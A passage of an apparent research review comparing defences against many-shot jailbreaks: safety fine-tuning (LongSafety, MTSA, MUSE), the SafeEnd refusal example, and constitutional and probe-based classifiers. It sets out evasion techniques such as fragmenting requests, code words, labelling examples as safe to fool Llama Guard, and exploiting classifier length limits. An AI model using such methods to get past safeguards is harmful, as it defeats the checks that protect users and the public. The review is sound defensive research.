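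In tests by Huang and colleagues, the short version delivered 64% of the full version's gain on Llama and 62% on Qwen, so most of the benefit came from the questions and answers themselves. The long text added another 4 to 5 points. With 1,000 test questions, chance could produce a difference of that size on one model, but is less likely to do so on both. These results support a milder conclusion than the one Huang and colleagues draw, which is that a developer can't get long-context safety by combining short safety data with general long-context training.

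The existing short datasets did much worse than the short version of LongSafety, which suggests that the choice of questions matters at least as much as prompt length.

Protection seems to have carried over better from long samples to short prompts than from short to long. On SALAD-Bench, where the prompts are short, the full version scored more than twice as high as the short one. Perhaps the long samples taught the models to spot a harmful request surrounded by other text, which would also help against short prompts that disguise the request. *When Long Helps Short* (2025) reports a similar effect on general ability. Fine-tuning on long examples generally improved a Llama 3 model's performance on short tasks.

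The control reveals very little about many-shot jailbreaks. Stripping a many-shot sample down to its last dialogue removes the attack altogether, and what remains is an ordinary example of good behaviour. The paper also groups the many-shot test with others when it reports scores:

- The five test tasks that also appear in the training data include the many-shot one. Training changed the models' average score on this group by between −4 and +4 points, and raised it more on the five unfamiliar tasks in all six models.
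- Three tasks have harmful text throughout: the many-shot task and two about crime novels. On these, the average rose by 5 to 17 points.

The many-shot score could have risen, stayed level or fallen without contradicting either average.

Huang and colleagues also raised the test limit to 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, above the trained length. Five of the models kept roughly their full gain or increased it, while Llama 3.1 8B's gain shrank from 7 points to 1. But these limits are maximums, and the average test sample has 41,900 tokens, so many prompts were far shorter than the limit, and some were no longer than the training prompts.

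### Other evidence that length matters

A model that picks the safe option from a list may still write something harmful when it answers freely. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *LongSafety*, a separate benchmark with the same name, and judge written answers instead. They put risky instructions before or after related documents averaging 5,424 words. Llama 3.1 8B answered safely 74% of the time when it saw only the instruction, and 13% of the time with the documents included.

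The 13% figure exaggerates the drop because it counts only cases where the model answered safely in both positions. If the two positions were independent, the rate for each would be about 37%, which is still half the short-prompt rate. All 16 models tested did worse with the documents. Lu and colleagues did not test many-shot attacks. The relevance of the documents accounts for part of the decline, and length alone has less consistent effects. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that padding of up to 200K tokens made some models refuse more often and others less.

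Safety classifiers, which label text as safe or unsafe, allow a cleaner comparison because developers train them almost entirely on short text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested such classifiers on inputs of 256 to about 33,000 words. When an unsafe passage was buried in harmless Wikipedia text, the share that the classifiers caught fell from 76% to 25% as the input grew. When copies of the unsafe passage filled the whole input, it fell only from 85% to 67.5%. Training on short text therefore carried over fairly well to long inputs as long as harmless material didn't dilute the harmful part. A many-shot jailbreak is closer to the undiluted case, which is mildly encouraging. But detecting harmful text is a different task from refusing to continue it, and the repetition that helps a classifier detect harmful text also makes a many-shot jailbreak effective.

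No later public safety training set seems to use longer examples than Huang and colleagues' LongSafety, but some newer work tests whether safety training designed for other purposes holds up in long prompts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) examined two versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had gone through extra safety training. Both refused every harmful request that appeared outright in a long text, but they were less reliable when they had to piece the request together from fragments. They also refused 41% and 36% of harmless requests, compared with 1.6% for the original model. LongSafety may also have made models refuse more harmless requests, since Huang and colleagues' tests of general ability include none that merely look dangerous.

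## Multi-turn safety training compared with defences added to the prompt

Some safety training targets attackers who work up to a harmful request over several turns of a real conversation. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Kejia Chen and colleagues report that two such methods, MTSA and MUSE, also cut the success of many-shot jailbreaks by more than half on two small open-weight models, although neither method includes that attack in its training. In the same tests, adding one example of a refusal to the end of the prompt cut the success rate to about 4% without changing the model. This comparison strongly favours the added example, but some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent, and the researchers didn't test this defence against an attacker who knows about it.

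### Training on conversations that escalate

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker leads the model step by step, for example from general chemistry towards explosives. Unlike in a many-shot jailbreak, the model writes its own replies.

In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two models against each other. The attacking model learned tricks such as role play and splitting a request into innocent-looking parts, while the target model learned to answer safely. Training alternated between the two models for three rounds, each with 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts, and conversations had at most five turns.

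Training only on the last reply would miss the turn where a conversation started to go wrong. MTSA therefore takes two possible replies, r and r′, to the same conversation so far, s. It continues the conversation to its end from each, and scores the two endings as R and R′. The training then minimises

[(1/η) × (ln(π_new(r|s) / π_old(r|s)) − ln(π_new(r′|s) / π_old(r′|s))) − (R − R′)]²

Here π_old and π_new are the model's probabilities before and after the update, and η controls the size of the change. The loss is zero when the model has shifted probability towards the reply that led to the better ending, in proportion to how much better that ending was. Training therefore makes a reply less likely if it looks harmless but leads to a harmful one three turns later.

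In the team's own tests, the attacking model's success rate fell from 74.5% to 23.5% on Zephyr-7B and from 50.5% to 24.0% on Llama-2-7B. The training also worked against two multi-turn attacks it had not included.

Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MUSE*, used a tree search to find training conversations. The search tries different next messages, plays each conversation out for up to five turns, and returns to the most promising branches. For each successful attack, they paired the unsafe answer with a safer one that the model wrote when asked to reconsider. They also collected such pairs from middle turns that often led to a successful attack, then used direct preference optimization to make the safer answers more likely.

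The success rate of the team's own attack fell from 36% to 1.5% on Llama-3-8B, the model that supplied the training conversations. It fell only from 78.5% to 47.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, so the protection carried over less well to a different model family.

### Results on many-shot attacks

Kejia Chen and colleagues compared both methods with several defences that leave the weights alone. The table gives the percentage of many-shot attacks that succeeded on HarmBench requests, with the safety classifier LlamaGuard-3 as the judge:

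| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 39.5 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| MTSA | 28.0 | 16.5 | not tested | not tested |
| MUSE | 25.0 | 14.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Ten refusal examples in the prompt | 55.0 | 34.0 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| Filter for improbable text | 56.5 | 35.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Goal prioritization | 52.0 | 31.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
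| One refusal example at the end | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Goal prioritization, as the team ran it, generates five candidate answers and ranks them. Training did far better than any of the older prompt defences, which is some evidence that training on short, real conversations also helps against long, invented ones. But a quarter of the attacks on Llama still succeeded. In Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment, far fewer attacks succeeded on the same model after it was trained on many-shot attacks themselves, though that experiment used different requests and judges.

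The two training methods, MTSA and MUSE, each reduced attack success by about the same proportion in every test. This is odd, because methods built for multi-turn attacks should help more against those attacks than against many-shot ones. The team also tested a strengthened many-shot attack and two multi-turn attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, and repeated everything on AdvBench, a second set of harmful requests. Across all sixteen combinations of model, attack and benchmark, MTSA cut the attack success rate to 40–45% of its original value, and MUSE cut it to 36–41%.

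The effect varied much more in the original MUSE tests. On Qwen2.5-7B, the training cut the success rates of three multi-turn attacks to between 25% and 61% of their original levels, and it had no effect on an attack that translates requests into other languages. There may be a legitimate reason for the uniform figures, but another team should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on its details.

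### Which prompt length the numbers describe

The paper's main table is labelled as a 32-shot test, but its figures for Qwen and Llama match results at higher shot counts in a separate test. There, Kejia Chen and colleagues report that the success rate on Qwen rose steadily from 22.0% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256 shots, and the main table gives 39.5%. For Llama, they report a peak of 63.5% at 64 shots, which is also the figure in the table.

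The table may be mislabelled and show each model's worst result over all lengths. If so, the comparison is fair only if the team measured the defended models at the same lengths. If it measured them at 32 shots, Qwen's starting point should be 22.0%. MTSA would then have cut the success rate by 25% instead of 58%, and MUSE by 34% instead of 63%.

The paper reports only one many-shot result per benchmark for each trained model, so it is impossible to tell whether the training flattened the curve or only moved the intercept.

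### Costs in ability and over-refusal

These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B. Higher is better in the first four rows, and lower is better in the last two, which show how often the model refused harmless questions:

| Test | No defence | MTSA | MUSE | One refusal example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.1 | 74.8 | 75.8 | 77.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (science and economics) | 44.3 | 40.5 | 41.8 | 44.0 |
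| GPQA (expert-level science) | 29.5 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 29.0 |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 27.0 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 26.8 |
| XSTest (harmless questions that look dangerous) | 9.0 | not reported | 28.0 | 9.2 |
| OKTest (everyday questions) | 8.0 | not reported | 17.0 | 8.4 |

MTSA lowered Qwen's scores on individual tests by up to 5.5 points, and MUSE lowered them by up to 4.0. MUSE also raised Qwen's refusal rate from 19.3% to 25.6% on XSTest and from 1.6% to 11.6% on OKTest, so part of its protection may come from making the model refuse more requests in general.

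The original papers reported smaller losses. Yan and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's GSM8K score rose slightly and its GPQA score fell by less than half a point, though its score on MT-Bench, which tests conversation, fell from 7.14 to 6.71. Guo and colleagues found almost no change on MT-Bench. Their evidence on over-refusal conflicts, since their main results show a better XSTest score after training, but their text reports a 5.62% increase in wrongful refusals.

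One reason for the difference could be that Kejia Chen and colleagues seem to have trained their own versions of both methods, and a team rarely tunes a rival's method as carefully as its inventors did. Their starting scores for the original Llama-3.1-8B (78.1 on GSM8K, 29.5 on GPQA and 7.1 on MT-Bench) also match, after rounding, those Yan and colleagues had published for Llama-3-8B, an earlier model (78.14, 29.46 and 7.14). This may be a coincidence, but if the figures came from the MUSE paper, the reported losses come from comparing two different models. The increase in over-refusal doesn't depend on these scores.

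### Refusal examples and warnings in the 2024 tests

In early research on long many-shot attacks, Anil and colleagues tested two defences added to the prompt on Claude 2.0, using 256 harmful questions and attacks of 8 to 205 shots. The first defence put 20 harmful questions, each with a refusal that Claude 2.0 had written, before the attacker's text. At 205 shots, this cut the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. More refusals might have helped, but the team considered it impractical to adjust a defence to the length of each attack.

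The second defence added a paragraph before the prompt, warning the model that the question might be meant to trick it and that it was free to refuse. It also added a short reminder after the prompt to reply only if doing so did not conflict with the model's principles. The attack's success rate fell to 2% and was also consistently low at shorter lengths.

According to the paper's main text, these figures are for deceptive requests, but according to an appendix, they are for a mix of all four kinds of request. The appendix is probably right, because the undefended rates at 205 shots in the main experiment average 59% over the four kinds, close to the 61% here, whereas the rate for deceptive requests alone was 73%.

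Anil and colleagues left the effect of the warnings on usefulness to future work. This is a serious gap, because warnings that invite the model to refuse could also make it refuse harmless requests. The comparison also doesn't show why warnings worked so much better than refusals, because the two differed in placement as well as content. The warnings came both before and after the prompt, while the refusals came only before it.

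### One refusal at the end of the prompt

SafeEnd, a defence proposed by Kejia Chen and colleagues, suggests that the position of a defence in the prompt matters a great deal. It adds the same exchange after the user's question for every model and attack. In this exchange, a user asks how to bypass system security checks, and the assistant refuses and advises following security guidelines.

The team tried the exchange in three positions on Llama-3.1-8B, where the undefended success rate was 63.5%:

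| Position of the refusal example | Many-shot attack | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attacker's examples | 58.0 | 71.5 |
| Among the attacker's examples | 42.5 | 55.8 |
| After the user's question | 4.2 | 0.0 |

A single refusal at the end worked far better than the ten refusals in the older defence. The 2024 results fit this pattern, since the weak defence put everything before the attack and the strong one also put a reminder after it. Neither study tested a warning placed only at the start or compared a refusal with a warning at the end, so position may not fully explain the difference.

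SafeEnd's protection was also stable as attacks got longer. Between 32 and 256 shots, the attack success rate stayed at or below about 4% on Llama and Qwen and below 3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Without the defence, it reached 10.7% on Gemini and 12.1% on DeepSeek at 256 shots. This is better evidence about length than the paper offers for MTSA or MUSE, though 256 shots fill only a small part of a million-token window.

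The four models in the main comparison started anywhere from 10% to 64%, but all ended between 3.5% and 4.5%. The remaining cases could be real failures or mistakes by the judge. Testing the same requests without any attack would help separate the two, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

The attack prompts were also unusually uniform. Every harmful question in the examples began with "How can I", as did the question in the refusal example, and every harmful answer was a bulleted list. This similarity to the refusal example might help the model apply the refusal to the attacker's request. It can't be essential, because SafeEnd also stopped Crescendo and X-Teaming, which don't use that format. Still, many-shot attacks with varied wording would be a better test.

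### Harmful examples as temporary fine-tuning

The idea for SafeEnd came from research on real fine-tuning. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) took models that harmful fine-tuning had made unsafe and trained them for ten passes on a single refusal, the same one that SafeEnd uses. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 95.5% of dangerous requests, and training on the refusal reduced this to 0%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 98.8% to 10.0%, slightly below its rate of 12.1% before the harmful fine-tuning.

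Kejia Chen and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, argue that harmful examples in a prompt act like temporary harmful fine-tuning. In ordinary fine-tuning, each example has a gradient, which gives the direction to move the weights to make its answer more likely. The team proposes that reading N examples has the same effect on the question's internal representation, Z, as this change to the weights, θ:

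θ → θ − (η/N) × sum of the gradients of the N examples

Here η is the size of the step. If the change is small, the representation moves by an amount proportional to it. The defence then adds a second shift in the opposite direction:

total shift ≈ harmful shift + safe shift

The team argues that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because safety training has concentrated refusals in a small region of the model's internal space, which gives each refusal a strong, focused effect.

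The team measured the drift in representations by recording the internal activations at the end of a fixed harmful question and projecting them onto two directions, chosen using ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the activations moved steadily from the harmful group towards the harmless group as the number of examples rose from 1 to 16.

That result can be explained without the fine-tuning account, because almost any explanation of the attack, including the Bayesian one, predicts that a model's internal state will change as it moves from refusing to complying. The drift also predicts behaviour imperfectly. The question was already entirely on the harmless side in both models at 16 shots, yet even at 32 shots the attack succeeded only 22% of the time on Qwen.

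The paper's mathematics doesn't support calling the result a proof. The derivation defines the new representation as the one a gradient step would produce and works out what that step would do, but doesn't show that the model takes it. A separate formula, borrowed from earlier theory, rewrites the effect of each prompt token as a small change to the weights, but doesn't show that the change follows the gradient of the harmful answers. The team could have compared the measured drift with the drift from actual fine-tuning, but didn't report doing so.

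The formula also divides by N, so it averages the gradients. With a fixed step size η, a hundred similar examples would move the representation about as far as one, while the drift and the attack's strength both grow with length. To match that growth, η would have to increase with the number of examples, but a large step would undermine the assumption that the change is small.

A more basic problem with applying the formula to SafeEnd is that, in models such as Llama and Qwen, each token can use information only from the tokens before it. An example that comes after the question therefore can't change the representation of the question. It can only change what happens when the model starts to write its answer. The formula also doesn't account for position, yet moving the refusal from the start to the end cut the success rate from 58.0% to 4.2%. A step-by-step version of the theory could give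 later examples more weight. A simpler explanation is that the last text before an answer influences it especially strongly.

Zhang, He and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a harmless task, summarising conversations, raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 30.9%. If examples in a prompt worked the same way, harmless ones should help an attacker. Dai and Patel found the opposite in a Llama-3.1-8B model, where adding harmless examples reduced compliance with harmful requests. The two studies used different harmless tasks, so this doesn't refute the comparison between prompt examples and fine-tuning, but it suggests the comparison doesn't hold beyond the cases that inspired it.

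This gives less reason to expect SafeEnd to work in situations the team didn't test, but it doesn't change the measured success rates.

### What an example after the question does to ordinary use

SafeEnd changes every prompt, including harmless ones. If a user asks for a cake recipe, SafeEnd follows the request with an unrelated question about security and a refusal to answer it. The model then has to ignore that exchange and answer the original request.

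Adding defensive text to the prompt lowered no standard test score by more than 0.7 points for any of the four models, and it added only about 0.05 seconds to a 64-shot query on Llama. Refusals of harmless questions rose by less than half a percentage point on three of the four measurements, but doubled from 1.6% to 3.2% on the fourth, OKTest with Qwen. That increase is small, but it matters because harmless questions far outnumber attacks on most services.

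The tests did not include labelling a new message after a long list of labelled ones, which is the harmless task most like a many-shot attack. In that task, SafeEnd would put a refusal between the new message and its label. One refusal was enough to override 256 harmful examples, so it might also disrupt a pattern of harmless ones. Long-document tests don't show whether this happens, because they don't require the model to learn a new task from examples.

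The added text can also interfere with other instructions. Kejia Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may interact with a system prompt or an application's format. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports such interactions for other defences. Adding examples made safety prompts that assign the model a role 2.0% more effective on average, but made prompts that set out a safety task 6.6% less effective.

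### Attackers who know the defence

The SafeEnd example is public and never changes. An attacker who expects it could write a prompt that tells the model how to treat whatever follows the question, or search for wording that works despite the example. Crescendo and X-Teaming adjust their messages during a conversation, but neither specifically targets SafeEnd. Kejia Chen and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attackers to future work.

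Other defences have failed this kind of test. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), attacks designed around a particular detector succeeded 81% of the time on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna, and the detector caught almost none. Attackers might find it harder to plan for a defence that varies its examples. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) describes a system that picks safety examples to suit each prompt and adds new ones when someone reports a new attack.

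MTSA has been tested against a more demanding attacker, a model that trained against the target for three rounds and still succeeded about 24% of the time. That figure covers conversations of up to five turns, so it doesn't show how well MTSA would resist a many-shot prompt designed against it. Training has one practical advantage over SafeEnd, which is that its effect is stored in the model's weights. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out SafeEnd's added example, but removing trained behaviour takes further fine-tuning or another successful attack.

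## Trained classifiers and the evidence on deployed models

Developers can also apply the targeted training to a second model, a classifier that blocks harmful-looking prompts or answers. The main model's weights don't change, so it learns from harmless examples exactly as before. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, say they chose this approach partly because fine-tuning a model on successful attacks had not reliably protected it in new settings, such as code instead of ordinary text. Sharma and Tong also worked on the 2024 many-shot paper.

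### What a classifier adds, and how it fails

A classifier that reads only the model's answer has an advantage against many-shot jailbreaks. Its input doesn't include the examples in the prompt, so adding more of them doesn't change how it judges a given answer. To succeed, the attack still has to produce a harmful answer, which the classifier examines.

A classifier that reads the prompt sees the examples, and hundreds of harmful answers should be easier to recognise than a single harmful question. But most such classifiers are language models too, and an attacker can write text to mislead them.

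Because attacks are rare, even a classifier with a low false-alarm rate can block far more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.38% of other requests. Out of a million requests, it would stop 95 attacks and block about 3,800 harmless requests, or 40 for every attack stopped. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it would block about five for every attack stopped. Anthropic has measured refusal rates close to both 0.38% and 0.05%.

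A classifier also covers only the subjects its developer chose. Sharma and colleagues trained one to detect information about chemical weapons, and they note that it was not meant to catch a plan for a bank robbery. It would also let through a many-shot attack that makes a model insult its users.

### Retraining after a new attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed that attackers will always find new attacks, and asked how quickly a developer could catch up. They used six kinds of attack, including many-shot jailbreaking, against GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Llama Guard 2, Meta's 8-billion-parameter classifier, screened the prompts.

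In the best method, the developer sees one or more successful attacks of each kind. A language model then generates 1,000 attempted imitations per kind, aimed at other harmful requests. The developer fine-tunes the classifier on the attacks, the imitations and an equal number of harmless prompts, then adjusts the blocking threshold so that the system refuses about as many training prompts as before.

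With one example of each kind of attack, this training cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% on altered versions. Much of the reduction came from the imitations. Across both sets of attacks, the success rate was about 12% when the team trained on the original examples alone and about 1.3% when it added the full set of imitations.

The other four methods did worse. In one, a language model wrote search patterns to match the text of known attacks. This method cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold after a single example, but it was much less effective against altered versions.

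Fine-tuning the classifier barely increased refusals of harmless prompts. That result is probably too favourable, because the harmless training and test prompts both came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

The many-shot results are harder to interpret. The ordinary many-shot attack never got past Llama Guard, even before any retraining, which is a point in favour of classifiers. Peng and colleagues got past it by adding a note to every example labelling the message as safe. Even then the attack never succeeded on GPT-4o, so the many-shot results come only from Llama and Mistral, and they appear only in a plot, without exact figures.

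The retrained classifier may have learned only to recognise the added note. The altered version of the many-shot attack used more shots, presumably with the same note in each, so it would not have exposed this problem. A better test would reword the note or trick the classifier in another way.

Llama Guard 2 also accepts at most 8,192 tokens, or about 65 shots at 125 tokens each, so the team cut the middle out of longer prompts. The missing part of a many-shot jailbreak looks much like the rest, so the cut probably did little harm in these tests. But if an attacker filled a million-token window and mixed in harmless text, a classifier with this limit would process less than 1% of the prompt.

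Rapid retraining works only if the developer notices the attack, and it can't take back the answers that attackers got before the update. Peng and colleagues therefore consider it better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges than to cases where a single answer could do great harm.

In 2026, Anthropic also introduced a classifier, after a jailbreak technique for Claude Fable 5 had prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". Altered versions may succeed more often. In the 2024 experiment, the success rate fell to 0.4% of its original level for familiar attacks, but only to 6.4% for altered ones.

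### Training from written rules

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers to stop attacks nobody had seen yet. They based the training data on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model without harmlessness training wrote requests and answers for each topic, and the team added variants by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. Including the permitted topics improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, probably because it helped them learn the boundary between permitted and forbidden content.

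One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the second classifier stopped the answer too late to withhold harmful information in 1.17% of cases.

The team first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single method that would get answers to ten such questions. They submitted 113 reports, but none contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. However, the prototype was far too strict for real use because it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

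Many-shot jailbreaking was not among the successful attacks. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than a measured success rate, because participants chose their own methods and took the easiest way to earn the reward. The most successful participants mainly exploited the grading, by rewording questions until they sounded harmless or by getting the model to give very long answers that happened to match the grading criteria.

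The team also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of defences:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Ordinary safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and a prompt classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training alone made little difference here, and the classifiers stopped most of the remaining attacks. The attack success rate on the undefended model is low, probably because many participants changed the meaning of the questions, so even a model that complied didn't give the answers the graders were looking for.

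A later version, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and limited to chemical weapons, was more practical. It blocked 95% of the test attacks, whereas the model it guarded blocked only 14% by itself. The team took some of its attack techniques from earlier research, including the 2024 many-shot paper. But the 95% is an average over a mixture of techniques that the team kept out of the training data, so it doesn't measure how well the system stops many-shot attacks.

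The new version refused 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. People who ask about chemistry would notice the increase more. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes.

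Running the classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model. Almost all of that came from reading prompts. In the traffic sample the team used for its estimate, the average prompt had about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600, so prompts made up 97% of the text the classifiers read. The answer classifier, which a many-shot prompt can't influence directly, therefore uses very little compute, and the amount doesn't grow with the length of the prompt.

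The training data seems to have included some very long prompts, since the team removed examples of more than 100,000 tokens for its experiments on classifier size. The prototype was also trained on long attacks that a language model had generated from templates. The later version did not use this set, whose supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the harmful ones.

### Reading the answer together with the prompt

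Attackers found two ways around these classifiers. They split a harmful request into fragments and scattered them through harmless text, such as the functions of a computer program. They also told the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so that its answer looked innocent on its own. Such tricks also made the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that two such tricks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other.

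Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. This was harder to evade but took 50% more compute, so they added a first stage that uses less compute to screen every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. It takes the main model's internal activations, which the model has to compute anyway, and turns them into a score with a weighted sum, at almost no extra cost. The training labels cover whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it. If every token counted equally, training would penalise the probe for treating the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless. The team therefore weighted the tokens:

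loss = Σ wₜ × error(y, zₜ), where wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ)

Here y is the label for the exchange, zₜ is the probe's score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ controls how unequal the weights are. The sum in the weight runs over all scored tokens s. Tokens with high scores dominate the loss, so a low score on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange adds little to it, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

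When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. About 5.5% of traffic reached this second stage.

The team paid outsiders to try to make each system answer eight questions about weapons. It counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

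| System | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Found per 100,000 attempts | Relative cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small classifier first | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

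The cost clearly fell, but the gain in robustness is less certain. The 198,000 attempts on the new system turned up one vulnerability. At the earlier two-stage system's rate, they would have turned up 1.7 on average, so finding one is no evidence of an improvement. At the first system's rate, the average would be 3.7, and chance would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The team also changed the rewards and half of the questions between tests, which makes the rates harder to compare.

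These rates measure how often people discover a method that works. They are not attack success rates either, because a method can work repeatedly once someone has found it. For both two-stage systems, no participant found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got the system to answer all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

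### Long prompts and the newer classifiers

Unlike an answer-only classifier, the exchange classifier sees the attacker's examples. It needs the prompt to decode a disguised answer, but that prompt could contain hundreds of dialogues designed to change its verdict. The trick that fooled Llama Guard 2 shows that this can happen to a weaker classifier. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a developer could add an answer-only classifier as a further check, but they tested the simpler design without one.

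The probe raises a different concern because it reads the activations of the model under attack. In two small models, Kejia Chen and colleagues found that harmful examples made the internal representation of a harmful question look more like that of a harmless one. A similar shift in a guarded model could lower the probe's score just as the attack began to work, and if the score stayed below the threshold, the exchange would never reach the second stage. The probe may well still detect the attack, since it keeps reading activations as the model writes the answer and was trained on harmful exchanges. Researchers could test this by comparing the probe's scores for the same harmful answer after 10, 100 and 1,000 shots.

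The published tests of the probe don't settle this. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the best version missed about 1.4% of attacks, but the team limited these exchanges to 20,000 tokens. That limit is 2% of a million-token window and fits about 160 shots of 125 tokens.

### Results on current models

Keeping the safeguards separate from the model lets a developer offer the same model with different levels of protection. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

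False alarms are still a problem. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent queries on some risky topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the safeguards were deliberately cautious and sometimes caught harmless requests, but were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% in the classifier study, because it counts sessions rather than single queries and the Fable safeguards also covered cybersecurity.

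*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reports no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break, and the costs across the four models differed by a factor of more than 100. Good protection is therefore possible, but a recent model from a large company doesn't necessarily have it.

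OpenAI also says that new safety training made GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". A trajectory is a whole run of a model's work or conversation, and the model usually writes much of it. Robustness across longer trajectories therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to many-shot jailbreaks, which use invented dialogue.

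None of these results gives the success rate of many-shot attacks at a stated number of shots, or separates the attacks the model resists by itself from those its classifiers block. Developers could measure both by running the same attack at several shot counts, with the classifiers on and off.

### Open-weight models

All of this protection depends on the developer controlling access. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through its developer's chatbot or API, where the developer can run classifiers for every user. People who run an open-weight model themselves can leave out both the classifiers and SafeEnd's added example.

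Rapid retraining doesn't reach those users either. Developers can't patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a bypass that works once can keep working indefinitely, as FAR.AI points out in *Security Stress Test*, its evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The developer of an open-weight model has to rely on whatever resistance it trained into the weights before release, which can be fragile. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the open-weight model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% after a simple bypass.

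## How much a partial mitigation is worth as context windows grow

Training that raises the intercept without changing the slope doesn't prevent many-shot jailbreaking, but it increases the number of examples the attack needs. That may be enough if the examples no longer fit in the context window. However, the number needed depends very strongly on the shape of the curve, and a million-token window can hold thousands of examples. Attackers can also shorten the attack by combining it with other methods, or repeat it until it works.

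### How many shots an attack needs

A developer first has to choose a danger level, L, the NLL at which harmful answers become too common to accept. Finding it requires sampling answers at several prompt lengths to see where the model starts to give in. Setting the power law equal to L and solving for the number of shots gives

shots needed = [C / (L − K)]^(1/α)

When the floor, K, is zero, this becomes (C/L)^(1/α). When K is at or above L, no number of shots is enough.

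With no floor, multiplying C by a factor r multiplies the shots needed by r^(1/α). The exponent is 2 when α is 0.5 but 20 when α is 0.05, so the same training can be worth very little or a great deal. A longer window helps the attacker. If it grows by a factor w, C has to grow by a factor w^α to keep the same attack out.

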